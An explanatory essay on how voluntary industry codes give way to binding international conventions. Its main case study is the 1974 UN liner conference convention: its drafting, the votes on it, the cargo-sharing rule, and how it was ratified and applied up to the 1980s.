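# When voluntary industry codes are replaced by binding international agreements

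## Industry codes, conventions and what it means for one to replace the other

Companies that do business across borders often write rules for their own conduct before governments agree on any, and governments sometimes then make a treaty on the same subject. Both happened within about three years in liner shipping, which runs cargo ships on fixed routes and timetables. In February 1971 ministers from Western Europe and Japan asked their shipowners to write a code of practice for liner conferences, the groups of shipping lines that serve the same route and agree common freight rates. The ministers wanted a text by the end of that year, according to *The regulation of liner conferences* (1972), a report by the secretariat of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The shipowners' association produced its code, but on 6 April 1974 a United Nations conference in Geneva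 adopted a treaty instead, the Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences.

Both texts dealt with familiar complaints about the conferences, such as how they admitted new lines and how little they consulted their customers. The shipowners' code was voluntary for shipping lines, whereas a state that joined the treaty had to make its own law comply with it.

### Voluntary codes and what gives them force

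A voluntary code is a written set of rules that companies or governments accept without a legal duty to follow it. According to *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation*, European merchants in the sixteenth century already had their own rules for exchanging money and goods and for settling disputes, and the rulers of the new nation-states later adopted and codified many of them.

Companies can write codes for themselves and their suppliers, associations for their members, campaign groups for industries they want to change, and international bodies for companies everywhere. Around 2000 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, collected 246 codes of corporate conduct. According to the legal scholar Sol Picciotto's *Rights, Responsibilities and Regulation of International Business* (2003), individual firms had issued about half of them, associations about 40 per cent, and coalitions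 and non-governmental organisations most of the rest.

A code without legal force can still be enforced through private penalties. Liner conferences had strict membership rules long before any treaty. A line that cheated its partners, for instance by giving a customer a secret rebate, could forfeit a performance bond or be suspended or expelled. A customer who used rival ships could lose rebates or be refused space on conference vessels. Customers had far weaker remedies for their own grievances. The shipowners' association and the Western European shippers' councils, which represented customers, had agreed joint recommendations on twelve subjects, from port surcharges to the rules for pallets, but neither side could penalise a member who ignored them. When the councils took a freight-rate dispute with the Brazil/River Plate conference to the panel for such cases, the shipowners reportedly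 pointed out that its finding would not be binding, and the councils withdrew. The UNCTAD secretariat concluded that self-regulation did not reach matters that affected the public interest. The secretariat was not neutral, since it was arguing for public rules, but its conclusion is supported by the contrast between the conferences' penalties and the lack of any for ignoring the joint recommendations.

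Companies can also enforce a code through contracts. A retailer can write a code for its suppliers and decline to renew the contract of one that breaks it, and a certification scheme can restrict its label to firms that pass its checks. Insurance can have a similar effect. Tanker owners who joined a voluntary oil-spill scheme in 1969 had to show that they could pay the claims they promised to meet, which usually meant carrying cover. A company that advertises its good behaviour can also face claims under ordinary law. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a false-advertising suit against Nike over its publicity about working conditions at its suppliers. Trade law goes further. Picciotto points to World Trade Organization agreements that oblige member states to base certain national rules on international standards, which makes some food standards in effect mandatory for governments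 even though the bodies that write them regard them as voluntary.

Virginia Haufler (1998), in *Beyond Government*, counted reputation among the most valuable assets of many corporations and saw a code of social responsibility as an advantage with customers and employees. It is less clear how much this changes conduct. Picciotto, citing a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, found some evidence that firms with a code met its standards no better than firms without one.

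### Codes from companies and codes from governments

An industry-drafted code is a voluntary code written by the companies it covers or by their association. Governments write voluntary codes too, and the two kinds are easy to confuse because neither is binding. The OECD's 1976 Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the World Health Organization's 1981 code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes both came from governments. The OECD guidelines are recommendations that governments jointly address to companies.

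Who drafts a code affects what goes into it. In 1998 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, examined the labour provisions of about 215 codes. Most, especially those drafted by companies, used standards that the drafters had devised themselves. No more than a third mentioned international labour standards, even in general terms. Only 15 per cent mentioned freedom of association or collective bargaining, and trade unions or non-governmental organisations had helped draft almost all of those.

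Authorship also affects how readily a text can become a treaty. K. Russell LaMotte, in a chapter of Martella and Grosko's *International Environmental Law* (2014), observed that most environmental treaty law began as non-binding guidance or resolutions and gradually became binding. LaMotte was writing about texts negotiated between states, which already contain some of the compromises that a treaty needs. Codes that companies wrote among themselves lack those compromises, so the observation cannot be assumed to apply to them. Some codes do not fit neatly into either group. Shipowners drafted the 1971 liner code, for example, but at the request of governments that wanted to approve the result.

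### How states make a convention

A convention is a treaty between many states, binding in international law on those that join it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation" (Tractatenblad, 1972). The liner convention is therefore a treaty even though its name includes "code of conduct". A convention normally places duties on states rather than directly on companies, and the states must then pass laws or take other measures that reach the companies.

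The process usually starts with a mandate, in which an international body decides that negotiations should begin and what they should produce. For liner shipping, the mandate came in December 1972, when the UN General Assembly called for a conference to adopt a convention or some other legally binding instrument. The Assembly thus decided that the instrument should be binding before anyone had agreed on its contents. A mandate can also come years after international work on a problem begins. Governments in the UN Environment Programme called for studies of mercury pollution in 2001, set up a committee to negotiate a treaty only in 2009, and agreed on the text of the Minamata Convention in January 2013.

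A preparatory committee worked on the liner text before delegates met in Geneva for two sessions, in late 1973 and in the spring of 1974. According to UNCTAD's *Final Act (including the Convention and resolutions) and tonnage requirements* (1975), 79 states took part in both. The chairs of the three main drafting committees came from Bulgaria, Ghana and Mexico. Shipowners' associations and shippers' councils attended as observers and had no vote.

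Adoption fixes the text of a convention but does not bind any state, including those that voted for it. Delegates may adopt the text by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, or by vote. At an international conference, the default rule requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. The liner convention passed by 72 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions.

States may then sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process, but it also obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. Ratification is the formal act, after signature, by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations. A state that did not sign in time can usually accept them by acceding instead. A party is a state that has formally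 agreed to a convention's obligations. It becomes one when it lodges its ratification or accession document with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, according to the website of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Brazil signed the Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences in June 1975, but the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows no ratification, so Brazil never became a party.

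Even ratification may have no effect for years, because most conventions bind no one until they reach an entry-into-force threshold, which is a minimum number of member states and sometimes a minimum share of the industry. The liner convention required at least 24 states that together had at least 25 per cent of the world's 1973 tonnage of general cargo and container ships, followed by a six-month wait. It entered into force on 6 October 1983, nine and a half years after adoption.

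Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the general rule is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. International law has no legislature, so a treaty gets its force from the agreement of each state that joins, and a majority of states cannot agree on behalf of the rest. In December 1983, 59 countries were party to the liner convention but the United Kingdom was not, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1983). Parties may also withdraw. Belgium, which had ratified the convention in 1987, gave notice in October 2019 and left a year later.

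### The Group of 77 and the value of a vote

The Group of 77 is the coalition through which most developing states negotiate at the United Nations. It formed in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. The group agrees on common positions before large meetings. Its ministers settled one such position, *The Declaration and Principles of the Action Programme of Lima* (1971), in Lima about five months before an UNCTAD session in Santiago. It covered shipping as well as commodities, finance and technology.

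Cohesion of this kind matters a great deal where companies have no vote and each state has one, whatever the size of its economy or merchant fleet. For example, on 30 November 1972 the General Assembly's economic committee considered a draft mandate for the liner treaty, which Sri Lanka had introduced on behalf of some fifty states. The United Kingdom proposed five amendments. One, which would have left open whether the outcome should be a treaty, lost by 88 votes to 30. Another, which would have added the shipowners' code to the drafters' working documents, lost by 85 votes to 21, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Second Committee (Part II)* (1972). The committee then passed the whole resolution with 93 votes in favour, 26 abstentions, and Denmark, France and the United Kingdom against.

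In the UN General Assembly's *Second Committee, 1505th Meeting* (1972), New Zealand's delegate doubted that this victory was worth having, although his country depended on foreign ships and shared many of the developing states' complaints. He argued that majority voting could not force the shipping countries to accept a code, and that their cooperation was vital to carrying it out. India's delegate replied that he did not expect a code based on self-regulation to make shipowners any more attentive to wider interests than they had been so far. Developing states could outvote the large shipping nations on what the convention contained, but they still needed some of those nations to join, because the later tonnage requirement meant that it could not take effect without states that had a good share of the world's ships.

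### Five outcomes

Replacement is the change by which a convention takes over the matter that a voluntary code had governed. It is one of several things that can happen when a code and a proposed treaty meet:

- The code ends when the treaty takes over. Tanker owners and oil companies closed their voluntary compensation schemes for oil spills in 1997, once treaties covered much of the same ground.
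- The treaty takes in the code's text. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made binding a procedure from earlier voluntary codes, under which an importing country decides in advance whether to accept a hazardous chemical.
- States adopt the treaty against a rival code. This happened in liner shipping in 1974.
- Code and treaty run side by side. Companies kept rules against bribery in their own codes after OECD members agreed a convention on bribing foreign officials in 1997.
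- No treaty comes. Developing states wanted a mandatory international code on the transfer of technology and rich states a voluntary one, if any, and the argument dominated UNCTAD's discussions of the subject for almost a decade, as Geoffrey Oldham recalled in STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD III Santiago*.

A case can move from one outcome to another, and the date of a treaty's adoption is a poor guide to when companies had to change anything. The liner convention was adopted in 1974 but replaced nothing in law until 1983. The absence of a treaty is also hard to interpret. Companies may have adopted a code to prevent, delay or weaken binding rules, which is known as pre-emption, but states can also fail to agree on their own, as they did in the technology talks.

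The cases that follow come from liner shipping, oil spills, air crashes, the conduct of multinational companies, pesticides, tobacco and ship recycling. In each field, a written code and a treaty, or a serious attempt at a treaty, dealt with the same conduct, and enough documents survive to work out who drafted what. The cases are not a random sample, and one would be hard to draw because, as Haufler noted in 1998, voluntary agreements and corporate codes had no central repository. Well-known successes are also easier to find than failures. A convention that enters into force leaves a date, a depositary and a list of parties, while a code that lapsed or a treaty proposal that was abandoned in committee may leave almost no record. The proportion of codes that gave way to treaties here therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general.

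## How a shipowners' code became a United Nations convention, 1963–1974

Liner conferences were among the earliest cartels in international trade, and a 1965 trade directory listed about 360 of them. Besides charging common freight rates, many conferences divided up the ports and sailings on their route, and some ran a pool that entitled each line to a fixed share of the cargo or revenue. Customers had complained about this power for decades. A British royal commission reported on it in 1909, and a US House of Representatives committee did so in 1914. By the 1960s, most of the demands for international control came from developing states.

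### How a conference worked

Most conferences kept their agreements secret, so the UNCTAD secretariat had to infer many of their rules from their behaviour when it surveyed them for its 1972 report. A line that wanted to join applied to the existing members, who used unpublished criteria to decide. The members set freight rates among themselves. They rarely consulted customers before an increase or explained how they had arrived at the figure, and they could impose surcharges without notice. The conference's headquarters usually had the authority to change rates, and exporters had no seat on the rate committees.

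Conferences used loyalty arrangements to keep their customers. Under a dual-rate contract, exporters paid less if they promised to use only conference ships. Under a deferred rebate system, exporters paid the full rate, and the conference later refunded part of it if they had stayed loyal in the meantime. An exporter awaiting $1,000 in rebates could lose all of it by booking a single consignment on a rival's ship. Some conferences also used "fighting ships", which they put on a route to drive a competitor off it.

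Few governments interfered. Courts tended to treat conference agreements as a matter of freedom of contract, and most states with laws against cartels did not apply them to shipping. The United States was the main exception. Its Shipping Act of 1916, as amended in 1961, required conferences to file their agreements and tariffs with a federal agency that could reject them, and banned deferred rebates and fighting ships. In September 1971 the West German Cartel Office ordered two lines to stop making rebates conditional on loyalty, but a Berlin court set the order aside nine months later.

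Liners call at their scheduled ports whether or not much cargo is waiting. Supporters of the conferences made a serious case that common rates allowed lines to keep serving ports where they lost money. Even the critics in the Group of 77 mostly wanted to change the conferences rather than abolish them.

Developing states objected to the cost of shipping and to which lines carried their trade. At UNCTAD's second session, in early 1968, a Brazilian delegate argued that the existing shipping conventions favoured the carrier over the customer, and so worked against developing countries. Many states saw shipping costs as a major cause of their balance-of-payments difficulties, according to AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African governments. These states owned few ships. In mid-1973 Sri Lanka had about 32,000 gross tons of general cargo ships, Nigeria about 96,000 and Ghana about 115,000,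 while the United Kingdom had 6.6 million tons of general cargo and container ships. To build up a national line, a government had to get it into the conference that served the country's trade, whose members were the line's future competitors.

The 1968 session asked for a working group to review shipping law, and UNCTAD set one up in April 1969. A Dutch delegate had warned that shipping was a private activity in his country, and that his government could join in regulating it internationally only if this was clearly in the general interest. AALCO recorded that the group's first list of topics covered ship charters, marine insurance and bills of lading (the documents a carrier issues for cargo). The list did not include liner conferences, which the group did not decide to take up until February 1971.

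### European self-regulation, 1963–1971

By then Western European governments had been trying for eight years to settle the matter without legislation. Their shipping ministers passed a resolution on it in March 1963, and that December the conference lines and the Western European shippers' councils signed a Note of Understanding. The note provided for regular consultation, but the joint committee meant to carry it out did not start work until 1965.

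The committee's twelve joint recommendations dealt with practical matters, such as measurement rules, heavy loads, standard container sizes, the availability of tariffs and notice of rate increases. None covered the admission of new lines, the division of cargo or the method of setting freight rates, the points that mattered most to developing states. The Committee of European National Shipowners' Associations (CENSA), which had negotiated the recommendations, was in touch with about 170 conferences but could not give orders to any of them. It acknowledged that conferences with members from outside its group might be less inclined to follow its advice.

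The Note of Understanding created a panel of six to consider disputes, three named by the shipowners and three by the shippers' councils. The panel had no casting vote, and the parties were to consider its findings "in a spirit of mutual acceptance". The Brazil/River Plate dispute arose after the conference switched its tariff from dollars to Deutschmarks and the mark rose, which made the same tariff more expensive for anyone who earned other currencies. The shippers' councils wanted a reduction to compensate, but they dropped the dispute because a finding would not bind the shipowners. Currency changes were one of the twelve subjects on which the two sides had joint recommendations, so the system should have been able to handle this dispute. The UNCTAD secretariat, which took its account of the dispute from a Dutch financial newspaper, knew of no case in which the panel had completed its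 work. Exporters in Brazil or Argentina had no access to the panel anyway, because the Note of Understanding covered only European shippers.

The next attempt came from a British committee of inquiry under Viscount Rochdale, which the government had appointed in 1967. The Rochdale Report of 1970 accepted most of the shipowners' case. It found closed conferences with coordinated sailings desirable on most deep-sea routes, but blamed secrecy and poor consultation for much of the criticism of conferences. It recommended that conferences serving British ports should have to adopt a published code to operate. Government, shipowners and shippers would negotiate the details. Independent accountants would prepare cost and revenue figures for shippers and government representatives, either when a conference proposed a tariff change or every two to three years.

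The ministers from eleven Western European countries and Japan who met in Tokyo in February 1971 asked the shipowners' body, CENSA, to write the code in cooperation with the European shippers' councils. Once the governments had approved the text, the shipowners would work to get their conferences to adopt it. The ministers' instructions were more detailed than Rochdale's recommendations but in some respects weaker. The ministers asked for an aggregated analysis of trends in costs and profits but did not mention independent accountants. Rochdale had wanted shippers to sit on the panel on admission disputes, whereas the ministers asked only that the panel consider shippers' views. They also ruled out government and intergovernmental officials from chairing an independent panel on commercial issues.

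The threat of United Nations rules probably affected the timing and limits of the CENSA code more than the decision to have one. Rochdale had called for a published code the year before the Tokyo meeting, largely on grounds of British national interest, and had suggested that Britain help develop an international accord. The meeting took place in the same month that UNCTAD's working group decided to examine conferences, and the ministers wanted self-regulation to continue "to the greatest possible extent". They told the shipowners to take account only of UNCTAD resolutions that had passed unanimously, which meant those that the shipping states had themselves accepted.

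### The debate of 30 November 1972

At UNCTAD's third session, in Santiago in the spring of 1972, all groups of states agreed that a universally acceptable code for liner conferences was urgently needed, but they left open whether it should be a treaty. CENSA had meanwhile finished its Code of Practice for Liner Conferences, which circulated as an UNCTAD document. In the General Assembly's economic committee that November, the Group of 77 asked for a decision to make the code legally binding, and the states with large fleets tried to postpone that decision.

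Japan's delegate argued that everyone wanted a code and disagreed only about its form, so the committee should settle the contents before choosing the form. He thought a treaty was too rigid for a business as complex and fast-changing as liner shipping. Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands took much the same position. Nigeria's delegate replied that choosing a convention was a political decision, like the recognition in Santiago that a code was needed, and that the technical work of drafting could follow. He added that everything in the text was open to negotiation, but he ruled out letting the conferences continue to regulate themselves.

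Norway raised a different objection, about the powers of governments. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting, the Norwegian delegate said that his government dealt with its shipping industry largely by persuasion, and that on many of the topics in the proposed code it neither had nor wanted the power to give orders. Norway could therefore accept less of the code as a treaty that public authorities had to enforce than as an informal arrangement. Sri Lanka's delegate found this hard to believe of governments that could freeze wages and prices by decree. India's delegate thought that Norway had misunderstood the proposal. A convention would set ground rules, and companies would take breaches to arbitration, so no ministry would need to give orders to a shipping line. The British delegate found this confusing, since India wanted a legal regime for conferences but implied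 that governments would not have to regulate anybody.

India's description turned out to be fairly close to the final text, under which disputes went to a procedure between the companies themselves. But states that joined had to pass the laws the convention required, and their courts had to enforce any settlement both sides had accepted.

The United States made the fullest case for keeping the code flexible. It argued that container ships, barge carriers and consortia of container lines were changing the industry, and that nobody had experience of regulating liner conferences internationally. The first version of a code was unlikely to be perfect, and a bad one could ruin companies in rich and poor countries alike. States could amend a resolution quickly, whereas a treaty would have to go through ratification and parliaments. Brazil's delegate answered that negotiators could write flexibility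 into a convention. The amendment clause of 1974 showed that the American worry had some substance. An amendment circulated by one party would fail if any other party objected within twelve months, although review conferences, starting five years after entry into force, could also adopt changes.

Norway's delegate also questioned whether a treaty would help the states that were asking for one. He argued that if rigid rules reduced the volume of liner shipping, the weaker developing countries, with little cargo and poor ports, would suffer first. Nobody in the debate gave figures for or against this claim. Sri Lanka's delegate argued from principle, citing the UN Charter's article on the progressive development of international law. He saw the real question as whether the maritime powers had the political will to act for the common good.

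New Zealand disagreed with the Group of 77 mainly about tactics. Its delegate expected that the world would eventually need something more binding than the CENSA code, but he doubted that a majority could impose it, and he urged the committee to let the shipping states have their way for now. Those states' governments would have to persuade, and if necessary compel, some very powerful companies, and a majority that overrode them would give them a good excuse to stop cooperating. Greece, which counted itself a developing country although it had one of the largest merchant fleets, also warned that a convention without the maritime powers would be self-defeating. India's delegate answered that New Zealand had underestimated the value of its own vote.

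The votes showed that the Group of 77 could win without the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union and its allies supported Britain's amendment to leave the form open, because they thought the draft went beyond what had been agreed at Santiago, and they abstained on the resolution as a whole. They voted against a British attempt to delete a reference to the special needs of developing countries, which failed by 99 votes to 15. Before the voting, Britain had asked for a five-minute break so that the shipping states could consult one another, and lost by 38 votes to 37. A British delegate later explained that these states had wanted to decide whether their objections were strong enough to justify voting against the resolution. Only three states voted against it, and most of the others with large fleets abstained. The Dutch delegate reserved his government's position on any treaty that might result.

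### Drafting and adoption, 1973–1974

The resolution set up a preparatory committee of 48 states. The sponsors had proposed 38, but they accepted an Australian amendment that made room for countries that were neither developing nor major shipowners. The committee met twice in 1973 and sent a draft to the conference that opened in Geneva that November.

The UNCTAD secretariat played a large part in drafting the convention. Its 1972 report proposed rules on membership, shares of trade, pooling, sanctions, self-policing, loyalty arrangements, consultation, freight rates, surcharges and currency changes, in that order. The convention covers nearly all the same subjects in nearly the same order. A shared outline is weaker evidence of authorship than shared wording, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. The secretariat also prepared glossaries for the delegates and, between the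 two Geneva sessions, put the draft into legal language, as UNCTAD's *United Nations Conference of Plenipotentiaries on a Code of Conduct* (1975) records.

Three committees of delegates worked through the draft in November and December 1973 and agreed unanimously on a large number of paragraphs. They remained stuck on the role of governments, the division of cargo, the settlement of disputes and the rules for setting rates. The president of the conference, C. P. Srivastava of India, then offered a package of compromises:

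- Governments could take part in consultations between lines and customers but could not make the decisions.
- The national lines at the two ends of a route would have equal rights, and lines from other countries would receive 20 per cent.
- Disputes would go to compulsory conciliation, in which outside experts recommend a solution, and the recommendation would bind only those who accepted it.
- At least twelve months would pass between one general rate increase and the notice of the next.

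Srivastava adopted a proposal from the socialist states of Eastern Europe on the criteria conferences should use to set their rates. The Group of 77 and France later sponsored the proposal too.

All the developing and Eastern European socialist states at the conference accepted the package, as did some of the rich market economies. Other rich states rejected it or reserved their position. The states that accepted the package promised not to reopen it, so the main points of the treaty were settled for most delegates when they returned to Geneva on 11 March 1974.

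The developing states also made concessions in the package. India had spoken in 1972 of arbitration, which normally ends in a binding award, but had to settle for conciliation. Some delegations had wanted local conciliation for certain disputes, and the conference postponed that question until the first review conference. In the spring, the interval between rate increases also fell from twelve months to ten, and the figure of 20 per cent for outside lines became "a significant part, such as 20 per cent".

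The convention passed on 6 April 1974 with 72 votes in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland voted against it, and Canada, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand abstained, according to the United Nations' *Final Act of Conference of Plenipotentiaries on a Code of Conduct* (1974). Australia, Belgium, France, Japan and West Germany voted in favour. France had opposed the mandate less than 18 months earlier, and Japan had led the argument for a more flexible form.

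New Zealand's warning can be checked against this result. After the shipping states lost in New York, the United Kingdom, Norway, the United States and Japan still attended both sessions in Geneva, and many clauses passed without dissent. But several shipping states would not endorse the outcome. According to the tonnage table that UNCTAD published with the convention, the seven states that voted against had about 22 per cent of the world's general cargo and container ships, and the five that abstained had another 14 per cent. The majority had won over Japan, West Germany and France, which together had about 16 per cent, but not Britain, Greece, the United States or Norway. The British government had not changed its position by February 1976, when a minister reminded Parliament that Britain had voted against the convention (Hansard, 1976).

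On 1 May 1974, less than a month after the Geneva vote, the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order, the developing states' programme for changing the terms on which they traded, borrowed and dealt with foreign companies. *World shipping, UNCTAD, and the New International Economic Order* (Juda, 1981) treats the reform of liner conferences as part of the same movement, along with demands for a larger share of cargo and objections to flags of convenience, which let owners in rich countries register their ships elsewhere. Work on shipping law had begun in 1968 and the General Assembly had given its mandate in 1972, so the declaration cannot have caused the convention. But the same majority supported both, and both aimed to give developing states a guaranteed place in industries that companies from rich countries controlled.

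### The shipowners' brief and the convention

CENSA wrote its code for the governments of the main shipping countries. The ministers' instructions from Tokyo show which subjects those governments wanted it to cover, but the ministers left the details to the shipowners. The convention went further on most subjects.

| | Ministers' instructions for the CENSA code, 1971 | Convention, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
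| Drafting | CENSA, in cooperation with European shippers' councils | State delegations, with texts from the UNCTAD secretariat and a compromise by the conference president |
| Membership | Separate panel of conciliators for disputes over admission | Right of a national line to join any conference serving its country's trade, if it can run a regular service; decision within six months, with written reasons for a refusal |
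| Cargo shares | No instruction | Equal rights for the national lines at both ends; a significant part, such as 20 per cent, for other lines |
| Rate increases | Public tariffs; aggregated analysis of costs and profits as background for consultation | 150 days' notice, or according to regional practice; normally at least ten months between an increase and notice of the next |
| Consultation | Closer contact with shippers; easier access to conference representatives in developing countries | Consultation whenever either side asks, normally before a final decision; governments may take part |
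| Disputes | Shipowners' disputes to CENSA or a similar body; independent panels for commercial issues not ruled out | Compulsory conciliation on nine kinds of dispute; recommendations bind those who accept them |

Under the rules on general rate increases, a conference had to give 150 days' notice, and shippers could ask for consultations. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 days of the notice, the matter went to conciliation. The conference could still raise rates after the 150 days, even if the conciliators had not finished. It then had to wait ten months before giving notice of another increase, so shippers could normally count on about fifteen months between general increases.

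Parties could reject the result of conciliation, the same weakness that had made the European panel of 1963 useless. But the convention put pressure on them in ways the panel had not. One side could start proceedings without the other's consent, and the conciliators, always an odd number, could decide by majority. A party that rejected a recommendation had to give its reasons in writing and, if another party had accepted it, publish them. A recommendation that both sides accepted had the force of a court judgment in every state that was party to the convention. If a conference rejected a recommendation on a general rate increase, its customers could give notice, leave their loyalty contracts and use other ships, without losing the rebates they had already earned. Conferences were cartels that depended on their customers' loyalty, so this may have been a greater threat to them than a fine.

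The convention did more for shipping lines in developing states than for exporters there. National lines gained a right to join liner conferences and a claim to a share of the cargo, while exporters gained notice, information and a hearing, but no ceiling on freight rates. The general criterion, that rates should be as low as commercially feasible while allowing shipowners a reasonable profit, left much room for argument.

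### The 40:40:20 rule

The cargo-sharing rule became the best-known part of the convention under the name 40:40:20, although the convention never states that ratio. Article 2 gives the national lines of the two trading countries equal rights in the freight and volume of the trade that a conference carries between them (United Nations, 1974). Lines from third countries may acquire a significant part, such as 20 per cent, which would leave 40 per cent for each trading country's lines.

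Suppose a conference carries 100,000 tonnes a year between Ghana and West Germany. Ghana's lines have a right to 40,000 tonnes and West Germany's lines to another 40,000, however many companies each country has. Lines from other countries, such as Norway or Britain, share the remaining 20,000. The same shares apply to freight earnings, so West Germany's lines cannot keep the valuable machinery and leave Ghana's lines with 40,000 tonnes of low-paying cargo.

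A country's lines are entitled to their share but don't have to carry all of it. If Ghana's lines have enough ships to carry only 10,000 tonnes, the other 30,000 are divided among the remaining lines in proportion to their shares, with 20,000 going to West Germany's lines and 10,000 to the rest. If Ghana has no line in the conference, the whole 40,000 is divided in the same proportion.

| Tonnes out of 100,000 | Ghana's lines | West Germany's lines | Third-country lines |
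|---|---|---|---|
| All take their full shares | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Ghana's lines carry only 10,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Ghana has no line in the conference | 0 | 66,667 | 33,333 |
| No third-country line takes part | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The lines could agree on a different split, and national lines within a region could redistribute their shares among themselves. National lines could also meet their obligations with chartered ships, which helped countries that could not yet afford to buy their own. Where a conference had no pool, the national lines at the two ends could together vote one in, even if every other member objected. Decisions on matters that the conference agreement defined as relating to trade between the two countries required the consent of both countries' national lines, so a small new national line could block much larger competitors.

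The rule did not cover cargo carried outside the shipping conference. If independent ships carried another 50,000 tonnes between Ghana and West Germany, Ghana's lines had no claim to any of it. Delegates worried that independent lines could undercut the shipping conference without accepting its obligations, but the president's package had left the problem for later discussion. The delegates addressed it only in a separate resolution, asking independent lines to compete fairly and declaring that those that did should be free to operate.

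Lines that depended on carrying goods between other countries would lose the most, since they could expect only about a fifth of the conference cargo on any such route. Norway's fleet was far larger than its own trade required, and this probably influenced its vote more than its doubts about giving orders to shipowners did.

*The UNCTAD Liner Code* (1980), a critical essay in the bulletin of Britain's Institute of Development Studies, argued that rich shipowning states accepted the rule as a tactical compromise to head off a more fundamental challenge in the bulk trades, where ships carry whole loads of a single commodity such as oil or grain. That may be true of some states that voted for the convention or accepted it later, but it does not fit the seven that voted against it. The essay also gave reasons to doubt that the rule would help the countries it was meant for. Developing states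 with small fleets would find it hard to use their new rights, and those that had attracted large foreign-owned fleets to their flags stood to lose from the rule.

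## What the liner shipping convention achieved, 1974 to the present

The convention of April 1974 could not take effect until at least 24 states had joined and together held a quarter of the world's liner tonnage. Ghana ratified in June 1975, nine more states joined by the end of that year, and Cape Verde became the twenty-fourth party on 13 January 1978, less than four years after the convention was concluded, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. All 24 were developing states, and two of them, Niger and the Central African Republic, had no coast.

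The convention took another five years to meet its tonnage requirement of 25 per cent. Under Article 49, reproduced in i-law's *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences, 1974*, the count covered general cargo and container ships as listed in Lloyd's Register's tables for 1973. Ships that developing states added later therefore did not help bring the convention into force. South Korea, the Soviet Union and China joined in 1979 and 1980, but at the end of 1982 the 56 parties still fell short. West Germany and the Netherlands joined on 6 April 1983, bringing the total to 58 states and 28.67 per cent of the tonnage, according to UNCTAD's *Guidelines towards the application of the Convention on a Code of Conduct* (1986). The convention entered into force six months later.

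The UNCTAD secretariat called the threshold exceptionally stringent and thought the delegates had wanted wide support for a treaty that went so deeply into an industry's affairs and governments' powers. The threshold also gave the shipping states back some of the influence they had lost in the voting, because the convention did not take effect until two Western European states joined.

### The European compromise of 1979

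The members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had split three ways in the Geneva vote. Belgium, France and West Germany had voted in favour, but when they signed on 30 June 1975, each declared that it would have to respect the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty. That treaty gave companies from one member state the right to set up in another, which was hard to reconcile with a rule that reserved cargo for each country's own lines.

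On 15 May 1979 the Community's Council adopted Regulation 954/79, known as the Brussels package, which let the member states join on common terms. They attached these terms to their ratifications as reservations, statements by which a state changes or excludes parts of a treaty for itself:

- The cargo-sharing rule would not apply on routes between member states. It would also not apply between them and other OECD countries in the convention, if those countries agreed to the same.
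- On those routes the member states also set aside the minimum interval between rate increases and the rule that gave both countries' national lines a veto.
- Any shipping line established in a member state under Community law could count as a national line there.

The regulation also dealt with the share that the convention gave to each member state's own lines. *Liner Shipping* (Premti, 2016), a discussion paper for UNCTAD on competition in the industry, reports that Community lines could redistribute these shares among themselves and with lines from other OECD countries that offered the same treatment. If a conference carries 100,000 tonnes between Ghana and West Germany, for example, Ghana's lines keep their right to 40,000 tonnes, but West Germany's 40,000 tonnes are opened to British and Danish lines, and to Norwegian ones if Norway reciprocates. The European lines that depended on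 carrying other countries' trade would therefore lose much less than they had feared in 1974.

The convention still applied in full to developing states' trade with the Community, which was the part of the bargain that mattered most to them. Their lines could also still join conferences between rich countries as third-country carriers. But the UNCTAD secretariat saw a possible loophole in the definition of a national line. A European company could set up subsidiaries in several member states, become a national line of each, and claim cargo under several flags in those states' trades with developing countries. The secretariat did not try to predict how much this would matter.

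The compromise succeeded in getting shipping states to join. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom acceded on 28 June 1985, and Finland followed on 31 December, so five of the seven states that had voted against the convention were bound by it. Japan and Australia had voted in favour but never joined, and neither did the United States, Canada or Greece.

### Early use and the 1988 review

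For its first two years the convention applied mainly between developing states, between socialist states, and on the routes that linked West Germany and the Netherlands with other parties. It did not begin to affect most European routes until the second half of 1985. *The 1988 Review Conference on the Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences*, a paper the Greek economist Georgandopoulos gave in August 1987, lists the trades the convention had not reached, including those of Japan, the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and Canada.

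UNCTAD wrote to governments in February and August 1985 to gather evidence for the convention's first review. It received replies from 44 countries, some of which were not parties or had only just joined, and it also questioned liner conferences. The survey closed in late 1985, just as the main European states were joining, so it could provide little evidence about the trades where the convention had most to change. Georgandopoulos doubted that the review conference, due in late 1988, would have enough experience to work with.

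Developing states had been asking UNCTAD for help since the convention entered into force, and the secretariat wrote its 1986 guidelines mainly for them. Part of the difficulty was administrative, since a government had to pass laws, appoint an authority to deal with the conferences, decide which companies were national lines, recognise an organisation of shippers and nominate conciliators. The shippers' organisations needed staff who could examine a conference's figures, because a right to consultation did little for exporters who could not tell whether a proposed increase was justified. The secretariat urged these organisations to set up research units on freight rates.

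The convention also had no clause on which trades it covered, so the secretariat had to infer from general treaty law that it applied only to trade between parties. Some developing states indicated they would apply it to all their trade, including trade with countries that had not joined. States disagreed on whether it covered shipping services set up by agreements between two governments. These agreements often split the cargo equally between the two countries and could leave nothing for others.

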